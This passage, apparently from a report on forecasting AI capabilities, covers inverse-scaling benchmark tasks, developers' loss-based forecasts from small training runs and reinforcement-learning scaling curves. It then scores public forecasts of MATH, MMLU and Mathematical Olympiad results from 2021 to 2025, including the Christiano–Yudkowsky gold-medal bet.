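The largest model did worse with chain-of-thought prompting on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra. Adding "Let's think step by step" without an example rarely helped, and the largest model scored 0.3% on Memo Trap with this prompt. When the prompt lowered scores, the models often wrote no reasoning.

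### Learning the wrong task first

Wei and colleagues suggest that each contest task contains a true task and an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither, so they answer at random. Medium-sized models learn the distractor task, which gives wrong answers, and large models learn to do the true task instead. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor task is identifying whether the player won, and the true task is calculating the expected value.

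A simple model shows how this produces a U-shape. Suppose a language model uses the expected-value rule on a share $t$ of the questions, uses the winning rule on a share $d$, and guesses on the rest. The winning rule is always wrong on these questions, so

$$\text{accuracy} = t + \frac{1-t-d}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t-d}{2}$$

PaLM scored 20% at 8 billion parameters, which means that $d$ exceeded $t$ by 60 percentage points. The 1-billion and 62-billion models scored almost the same, 46.7% and 44.8%, but the smaller one may have been guessing, while the larger one may have used each rule about half the time.

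A forecaster could check this by adding questions on which good bets win and bad bets lose. Both rules give the right answer to these questions, so accuracy is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t+d}{2}$. A model that only guesses would get about 50%, and one that always uses one of the two rules would get 100%. The forecaster could then calculate both $t$ and $d$ from the two scores, and a rising $t$ would be an early sign of a reversal. This would only be a rough guide because the two tasks may affect each other, as Wei and colleagues note.

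The explanation is plausible, and the chain-of-thought results fit it, since writing out the calculation directs the model to the true task. But Wei and colleagues call it speculative, and they proposed it after seeing the results. The explanation is also very flexible, because someone can name a distractor for almost any task and, if the trend has not reversed, say that the models are still too small.

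### What the small models could have told a forecaster

No one appears to have registered a numerical forecast of GPT-4's accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, so the size of the error depends on which line a forecaster would have drawn. PaLM's exact figures allow a test of a few lines, each plotting accuracy against the logarithm of training compute. The largest PaLM model scored 88%. A line through the two smallest models gives a forecast below zero, effectively 0%, which is 88 points too low. A line fitted to the three smaller models gives 31%, which is 57 points too low. A line through the second and third smallest gives 71%, which is 17 points too low.

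That last method works only if scores have already started to rise again with model size. On Sig Figs and Negation QA, the 62-billion-parameter model scored lowest of the four, so there was no upturn to extend.

Another comment on the first-round announcement may be the closest to a correct prediction. The commenter pointed to a "kink" in many of the curves and suggested that larger models might reverse the trend, but did not say at what model size or when.

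A forecaster could reasonably have inferred that scores would eventually stop falling. A model that scores far below 50% on two-option questions has learned something systematic, which further learning might correct. People found the bets easy, and with chain-of-thought, the 62-billion-parameter model could already handle most of them. A careful forecast for GPT-4 would therefore have given substantial probability to both a high score and a very low one.

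Results from small models could not show when the trend would reverse, and McKenzie and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to predict this for a given task. They thought reversals made sense for tasks with distractors or misleading examples, but were harder to predict for tasks where the prompt conflicts with memorised text. GPT-4's failure on Memo Trap, a task of the second kind, is consistent with that view, but they already knew the result when they wrote.

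A model's results early in training can also be a poor guide to its later performance. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found eight tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, on which the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse as training went on. In the contest's own tests, the largest Anthropic model's performance on Resisting Correction changed direction more than once during one training run.

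### Inverse scaling since GPT-4

Most of the contest's tasks are no longer very difficult for frontier models. Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect. Memo Trap was again an exception, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with reasoning than without.

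Larger models still do worse on some individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems in tests of open models, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Small models averaged 66.1% on these problems and large ones 41.5%. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the researchers chose the problems on which larger models did worse.

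*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports similar cases in open models that process images, especially in spatial reasoning across several images. With chain-of-thought prompting, the smaller model still did clearly better in 96 of 375 cases, while 101 reversed. Some larger models therefore still did worse than smaller ones in 2026, but only in a minority of comparisons. Neither result covers the leading closed models.

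Researchers have also found a newer kind of inverse scaling, in which a model does worse the longer it reasons. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six models finished between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points below their peak accuracy. These drops may be somewhat overstated, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

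Some declines of this kind are misleading. Suppose 100 attempts at different problems are still running, and 60 would be correct if stopped now. Fifty of the correct ones finish, leaving 50 attempts, of which 10 are correct. More reasoning then fixes five of the other 40. Accuracy among unfinished attempts has dropped from 60% to 30%, even though no attempt got worse. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found this effect in two small models. Accuracy among unfinished attempts fell after about 2,000 tokens, but the attempts still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens improved by 8.5 points in one model and 20 in the other.

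This can't explain the declines that Gema and colleagues found, because they compared answers to the same questions at different reasoning lengths. In one of their tasks, the model has to count its fruits after reading that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1 was sampled five times per question, and with five distracting statements, its shortest answers were right 70% of the time and its longest 30%. R1's result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, since a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

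In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few solved examples largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke such failures. On four ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

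## Later developers' forecasts from small runs

Unlike scores on Hindsight Neglect, scores on most benchmarks simply rise with scale. The usual obstacle to forecasting these scores is that small models do little better than guessing. OpenAI left the hardest coding problems out of its GPT-4 forecast for this reason. Meta and the developers of OLMo 2 instead used the loss on correct answers as an intermediate quantity, which starts to improve before a model picks those answers.

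### Llama 3 405B on ARC Challenge

Meta trained Llama 3 405B with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations and released it in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of the model's score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

Meta based the forecast on small runs that used between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ operations to train models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. It took the best model size at each level of compute and fitted a straight line relating the loss on correct answers to training compute, on a logarithmic scale. It extended the line to estimate the large model's loss, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

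The line extends from $10^{22}$ to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a factor of 3,800, which Meta rounds to four orders of magnitude. That factor is almost four times the one over which OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's pass rates. The second step required a shorter extrapolation because Meta also fitted the S-shaped curve to its older Llama 2 models, some of which had used more compute than the small runs. But Llama 2 had different training data and split text into tokens differently, so Meta had to assume that a given loss corresponded to the same accuracy in both model families.

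According to Meta, the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score. It gives a graph but no figure for the error.

It is unclear whether Meta recorded the forecast before pretraining the model. The small runs came first, because Meta used them to choose the model's size (they suggested 402 billion parameters). Meta writes that the method can predict the score before pretraining begins, but it doesn't say that anyone wrote down a number at that point, and it published the forecast together with the result.

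The same document describes a gain in a small model that did not carry over to a larger one. When Meta added training problems from GSM8K near the end of pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K's validation problems rose by 24%. The 405-billion-parameter model's score barely changed, probably because that model could already do most of what the extra data taught.

Very few forecasts like Meta's are public. Meta's forecast and OpenAI's for GPT-4 are the clearest examples for models near the frontier, and neither comes with a numerical error. System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, mainly report the finished model's test scores, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer expected them. Forecast errors for each task are available only for smaller, open models.

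### The OLMo 2 model ladder

OLMo 2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the scores of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions from a "ladder" of 16 small models. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four different amounts of text. Training the whole ladder took $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, 3.2% of the 7B model's compute and 1.3% of the 13B model's. The largest run in the ladder used about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so the predictions extrapolate in compute by factors of roughly 80 and 200.

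The researchers predicted the loss on correct answers from the numbers of parameters and tokens, using a formula of the same form as McAleese's for GPT-4. Like Meta, they then converted loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The table gives relative errors, so an error of 10% could mean a forecast of 63% when the actual score was 70%.

| Benchmark | Accuracy error, 7B | Accuracy error, 13B | Loss error, 7B | Loss error, 13B |
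|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| PIQA | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| ARC Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

For both models, the forecasts on the first four benchmarks were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B.

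The predictions failed on the two ARC benchmarks and OpenBookQA. On the ARC benchmarks, the trend from the small models overestimated the loss, so the predicted accuracy was too low. On OpenBookQA, the predicted loss was nearly right, but the conversion from loss to accuracy was off by 8.2% for the 7B model, even using the true loss. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so chance can easily move a score by 2 points.

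Some of the accurate predictions were partly luck. On Social IQa, the prediction for the 7B model was off by 2.0%, but it would have been off by 4.7% using the true loss instead of the predicted one, so errors in the two steps partly cancelled.

Bhagia and colleagues mostly blame noise for the failures. They measured how much the loss of their largest small model fluctuated near the end of training, and compared this with the 7B model's error in the second step. The correlation across ten tasks was 0.82, and they recommend checking for such fluctuations before trusting a forecast. The check is sensible and takes little compute, but their own figures support it only weakly. The correlation drops to about 0.33 without Winogrande, one of two tasks they had left out of the main results because of noise. ARC Challenge, which had the largest final error, fluctuated less than the average task.

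ARC Challenge is also the benchmark on which Meta reported success. This may be partly because Meta predicted the loss from compute alone. When Bhagia and colleagues tried this, the error in the 7B model's predicted loss fell from 7.0% to 2.4% on ARC Challenge but rose from 1.3% to 4.3% on MMLU. Replacing the loss on correct answers with the loss on ordinary web text cut the error in the 7B model's predicted accuracy on OpenBookQA to 2.0%, but raised the 13B model's to 10.4%. A forecaster would not have known in advance which variant to use for each benchmark.

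Predicting accuracy in one step from parameters and tokens gave average errors above 30 points. Apple's later work favoured one-step prediction, however, so the choice of formula probably matters more than the number of steps.

The exercise is a backtest. The researchers already had the 7B model's configuration when they built the ladder, and they derived the small models' training settings from it. They also used a format that suits small models, in which a program picks the answer with the lowest loss. When a model has to choose a letter instead, it does no better than chance until it has several billion parameters, which leaves the ladder little to extrapolate from.

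### Looking for a better predictor than loss

Both forecasts assume that the small and large models learn from the same mixture of data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A curve that predicts accuracy from compute therefore applies to one data mixture, and a developer who changes the mixture needs new small runs.

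Average loss does not fully predict benchmark scores, because open models with the same loss on benchmark text had different scores. Ge and colleagues weighted some tokens more than others, choosing weights that made the loss track benchmark scores. In a backtest on more than 50 open models, they fitted the method to smaller models and tested it on larger ones. The mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 points.

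In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model the text of an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for example how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. They count and weight the tokens in different ways to produce 80 proxy metrics. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict an expert's solution well, so the metrics can show progress while the model's score is at chance.

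The first test was to rank 18 models by their performance on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Ranking them by loss on ordinary web text gave a rank correlation of 0.36 with the correct order, while a combination of proxy metrics gave 0.81 (1 is a perfect order and 0 means no relation). The researchers chose the combination on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, which guards against picking one of the 80 metrics that fit by chance. All 18 models already existed, so the test did not forecast the performance of new ones.

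A second test is closer to what developers need because it involves ranking 25 training datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform if trained on each. The best proxy ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly, using small models that required about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' benchmark scores required roughly 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy.

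The researchers predicted scores only in the third test. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 points with the proxy, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute.

The errors behind this average varied widely by benchmark. The proxy was the most accurate of the three on only five benchmarks. Its error on HellaSwag was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for loss, but on ARC Easy it was 4.9, compared with 0.1 for loss. Its largest error was 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, where the forecast for OLMo 2 had also been poor.

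This is a backtest on a single model. The curves relate accuracy to the proxy, so forecasting an unfinished run would first require extrapolating the proxy. Patel and colleagues extrapolated the proxy separately on six reasoning benchmarks, over about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of its range. They have not shown that they can extrapolate accuracy on such benchmarks, so the halved error applies to easier, multiple-choice tests.

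### Gains from reinforcement learning

None of these forecasts covers reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what frontier models can do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports the most detailed test of whether gains from reinforcement learning are predictable.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted an S-curve to the pass rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding an irregular early stretch of 1,500, and continued the run to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000, and the curve again closely matched the results. Three repeats of a smaller run suggest a margin of error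 of about 2 percentage points on a fitted ceiling.

The predicted ceiling depended on the type of curve. A power law fitted to the same part of the 8B run gave a ceiling of 100%, or 74% when the fit left out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500. The S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases.

But the second half of a run that is levelling off is not very hard to predict. Suppose the pass rate rises by 40 points in all, and the model makes half of this gain in the first 10,000 GPU-hours (both numbers are invented). With the steepness that the researchers fitted, 1.7, the model has made 94% of the gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. The second 50,000 hours add less than 2 points, so a forecast of no further change would also have been close. Knowing the ceiling early is still useful, because a developer can stop spending on a method that would improve the model little further.

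The forecasts also held only for stable training recipes. The researchers' original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which the S-curve does not predict. Ceilings vary between recipes too. In one comparison, calculating one part of the model with more numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a forecast made before that change would have been about 9 points too low for the improved version.

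The researchers say they fitted a curve partway through a run and then trained further to check it. This is closer to a real forecast than a backtest on old results is, but they published no predictions beforehand. Their longest extrapolation is also short, covering less than a threefold increase in compute. By comparison, they note that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

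### Other tasks and longer extrapolations

In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested the S-curve outside the training domain. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350. They also fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the pattern Meta had reported for its Muse Spark model in April.

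The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps, so a forecaster at step 200 would have had little basis for choosing between them. After that, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line. The other model levelled off, as the S-curve predicted, and the straight line overshot its results by more and more.

Ceilings were also much less certain than in the 100,000-hour run. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the model trained on both subjects scored 36.7% at step 200. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours, but 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The mathematics model's fitted ceiling was 100%, which is almost useless for forecasting because the curve's halfway point was far beyond any compute used in the experiment.

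Side effects on other skills are even harder to predict. Training on the same mathematics problems lowered Qwen3-14B's score on a tool-use benchmark from 30.9% to 22.7% but raised Gemma-3-12B's from 43.3% to 52.6%.

Pretraining loss may be a better guide to the results of reinforcement learning than the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggests. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. This is compatible with o1's large lead over GPT-4o at equal loss, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. A developer who fixes the amount of reinforcement learning in advance could perhaps forecast scores from loss, but most of the paper's runs ended well before scores levelled off, so they provide little evidence of how high scores would eventually go.

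Total compute alone is a poor predictor for agents, which work through many steps with software tools. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two runs with the same model, compute and number of tokens. The runs differed only in how the budget was divided between new tasks, new software environments and repeated attempts, yet their success rates differed by 14 points. The researchers found that adding environments helped most and adding attempts least. They claim that this order is general, but don't claim the same for the exact rates of improvement.

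Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, predicted agents' scores with a formula that included the mix of training data. They trained 849 models on varying mixtures of apps, tasks and databases, and tested the formula on the quarter of runs with the most compute, which used up to 16 times as much as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.029 on a normalised score, against 0.171 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. This was a backtest, and the models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, which may be easier to predict than reinforcement learning.

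Averaging over tasks also makes performance more regular. *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted the same kind of S-curve to models that learn from feedback during 12 hours of work, without further training. The curve fits the average of 134 tasks closely, but individual tasks much less well. The individual benchmarks in the Qwen experiments were also less stable than their average. A developer may therefore be able to forecast an overall score for agents while remaining unsure about any particular task.

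Some extrapolations for reinforcement learning in general are longer. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) checks its fitted laws at 10 to 100 times more compute, but argues that such laws do not exist for arbitrary environments. If so, a developer would have to establish that each new kind of training task has a trend before extrapolating from it.

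## Forecasts of MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

The developers made forecasts about their own next models. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best score any company's model would reach by a given date.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, which models must answer without a list of choices. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam that McAleese later used to forecast GPT-4. The other two benchmarks tested video recognition and how well image classifiers cope with pictures altered to fool them. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and gave probability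 distributions as well as single numbers.

These were the forecasts for the first date, June 30, 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high | Yes |

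The forecasters predicted that the best MATH score would rise from 6.9% in 2021 to 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped create the benchmark, found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. He and the other creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that, if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale.

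Google's Minerva reached 50% on MATH almost three years earlier than forecast, and its result was published on the day the first forecasting questions closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the questions had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 too low. The error in years is the better measure here because it does not depend on the exact closing date.

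The forecasts for 2025 were also far too low. A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025. The Hypermind forecasters had predicted a score 43 points lower for six months after that date.

Steinhardt concluded that capabilities had progressed much faster than the forecasters expected, and robustness to altered images more slowly. Steinhardt also thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. There were no registered forecasts to check this against, but Steinhardt's own published comments had been more cautious than the forecasts, and at least one person had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

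Steinhardt had two pieces of evidence against blaming the error on low effort, given prizes of about $20 per person per question, or on Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, had published a MATH forecast that did even worse than the group's. He later wrote that he was 90% confident the result would have been above his forecast's 95th percentile even without the software's limits. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without such limits. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

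The intervals were probably the more avoidable mistake. Few people had tried MATH by mid-2021, and one commenter noted, admittedly with hindsight, that scores on another language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. But a forecaster could have found such a precedent in 2021, and it would have justified giving a score of 50% much more than a negligible chance.

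### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, and gave reasons for them. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had assigned a 41% chance to a lower MATH score and a 66% chance to a lower MMLU score, so both results were close to the middle of the forecast distributions. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly better.

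Steinhardt's reasons for the forecasts also held up fairly well. He had listed changes that could raise MATH scores, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and most of them happened. His main omission was that larger models usually also train on more data. For MMLU, he correctly expected the gain to come from general improvement in language models rather than work aimed at the benchmark.

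Hypermind's forecasters did badly again on MMLU. Their median forecast in July was 72.5%, when, by Steinhardt's estimate, combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given 74.2%. Although their forecasts closed a month after Steinhardt's, the result was still far outside their distribution. On MATH, the result was within their range. One participant thought that Hypermind's traders were less well informed than forecasters elsewhere, and that showing them the current score may have lowered their forecasts. That participant had declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did.

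Two good forecasts are a small sample, and forecasters in July 2022 had seen Minerva's jump two weeks earlier, which made it easier to give another jump reasonable odds. The result also depended on whether the rules let models run programs. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs had scored 84.3% on MATH, about 15 points above the official June result. One of the benchmark's creators objected to counting this score because many contest problems become easy for anyone who can try a thousand cases by computer.

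### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 forecasting questions, many about risks decades away, and tried to persuade each other.

The superforecasters initially set the 95th percentile of their forecast for the 2024 MATH score at 55%. Minerva scored 50.3% around the time they entered these forecasts, and they raised them a lot in the final stage. The AI experts had started higher, though possibly only because more of them had heard about Minerva. One participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress."

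The forecasts were still too low. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by then. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions the paper highlights. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. For the three benchmarks, the figure is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

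| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row. Knowing about AI probably helped, but the climate questions suggest another reason. Experts may be optimistic about whatever technology they work on, and in AI the optimists happened to be right. On the climate questions, the experts also expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters, but they were more wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the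 superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

### People against simple rules

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily have produced. The superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

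The institute also compared people with two rules that need no judgement: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a forecaster who departs from these rules will usually lose accuracy.

The median of a group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. If scores follow a bell curve, the median forecast would rank at about the 84th percentile of individuals. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

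Taking the median of several forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low. Suppose five people forecast scores of 20%, 35%, 50%, 60% and 90%, and the result is 55%. Their average error is 20 points, but the median is off by only 5. If they forecast 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% and the result is 70%, the median is off by 40 points, the same as their average error. On the AI benchmarks, most forecasters erred in the same direction, so combining their forecasts could not have helped much.

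The institute's summary compares people with the simple rules only over all 38 questions, so it doesn't show whether the rules would have won on AI. Steinhardt's two rounds allow a rough check. For June 2022, the no-change rule would have predicted 6.9% on MATH, which was 43 points too low and slightly worse than the forecasters. For June 2023, it would have been 19 points too low on both MATH and MMLU.

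Extrapolating past scores would have given erratic forecasts. On MMLU, a straight line from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to the 67.5% of June 2022 gives about 79% for June 2023, which is 7 points too low but about half the error of the Hypermind median from July. MATH scores had hardly risen before Minerva, so extrapolation would have failed, as the other forecasters did. Immediately after Minerva, a line through the scores of August 2021 and June 2022 would have predicted nearly 100% for June 2023, about 30 points too high.

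There was no series of scores for Olympiad gold. No AI had won gold by 2022, so a forecaster using the no-change rule would have wrongly predicted that none would by 2025.

The trend rule would probably have done well on the steadier AI benchmarks and badly on MATH and the Olympiad, while the no-change rule would have done poorly on all of them. The finding that simple rules beat people comes mostly from questions on which little happened, so it is weak evidence for forecasting AI by extrapolating trends.

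### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems over two days. In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth or abrupt, and looked for a near-term prediction that could settle part of the argument. Yudkowsky thought that automated theorem proving might be missing only one key idea, and that it would not be at all surprising if an AI won gold in 2024. Christiano gave this about a 1% chance.

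Yudkowsky also argued more generally that people who say something will not happen within five years are right in most years, but tend to keep saying it until shortly before it happens. He doubted that anyone can reliably rule things out more than about two years ahead, except in very clear cases. Christiano replied that his confidence depended on how long and robust the trend was, and that there was almost no trend in theorem proving, which had attracted little investment.

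Christiano then went through the ten most recent Olympiads and found them easier than he remembered. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and some kinds of problem, such as geometry, suit computers. He raised his estimate to 8% for an AI winning gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of them. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

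In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that if Yudkowsky won, he would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take the loss as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and as a sign that his own error bars were too narrow. He did not think it would count against extrapolating trends, since there was no trend to extrapolate. A silver or bronze medal would not change his mind, because he considered that much more likely.

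Yudkowsky said less about what the result would imply. He considered early success at the Olympiad one sign that his view was right, just as fast economic growth before very powerful AI arrived would be a sign that Christiano's was. If steady measures of progress ruled out a gold medal within five years, he would become somewhat less confident, though by less than he thought Christiano should after a loss.

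Christiano offered Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for a win. The calculation compares the probabilities that each gave to what happened:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

The first figure is Yudkowsky's gain if an AI won gold, and the second is Christiano's if none did. An observer who had trusted the two equally would shift to two to one odds in Yudkowsky's favour after a gold. Christiano later called even that shift questionable because neither of them had thought very carefully about the Olympiad.

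In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes formal proofs, solved four of the six Olympiad problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). That was a silver-medal score. On the betting site Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% shortly before the July 2025 results, then fell to about 26% because nobody had heard of a company making an attempt.

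Google and OpenAI then announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Both were reasoning models. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

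The table compares the main forecasts by Brier score (lower is better). Some forecasters answered slightly different questions; Metaculus, for example, used a version of the challenge that required the developers to publish their system.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Metaculus | November 2021 | about 8% | 0.85 |
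| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | at least 16% | 0.71 or less |

Everyone in the table thought gold unlikely, including Yudkowsky, whose 16% was the closest forecast. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader said 30%, and another thought that most people who worked in deep learning would say more than 16%.

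Christiano explained part of his low forecast in a comment on the Manifold market before the 2025 contest. He wrote that he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew (he had been at the Olympiad in 2008), and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the subject on which they disagreed most. Wanting to stay consistent with his first guess had also kept his final forecast down. But he thought these biases were not the main cause of the low forecast, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

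He had also thought that if AI won gold, it would most likely be with a conventional theorem prover in a year with an easy paper, and that a language model was very unlikely to be able to do hard combinatorics. In 2025 neither model solved the hardest problem, so his 4% forecast looks better than his 8% one. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Gold therefore depended a good deal on which problems the organisers chose, which makes it weaker evidence about either man's view of AI. This does not excuse the forecasts, because they needed to account for the chance of an easy paper.

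### How much four questions can show

The tournament's AI results rest on four questions that were not independent. A stronger general language model does better on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and the Olympiad winners were also language models. A forecaster who underestimated progress in language models would have been wrong on all four.

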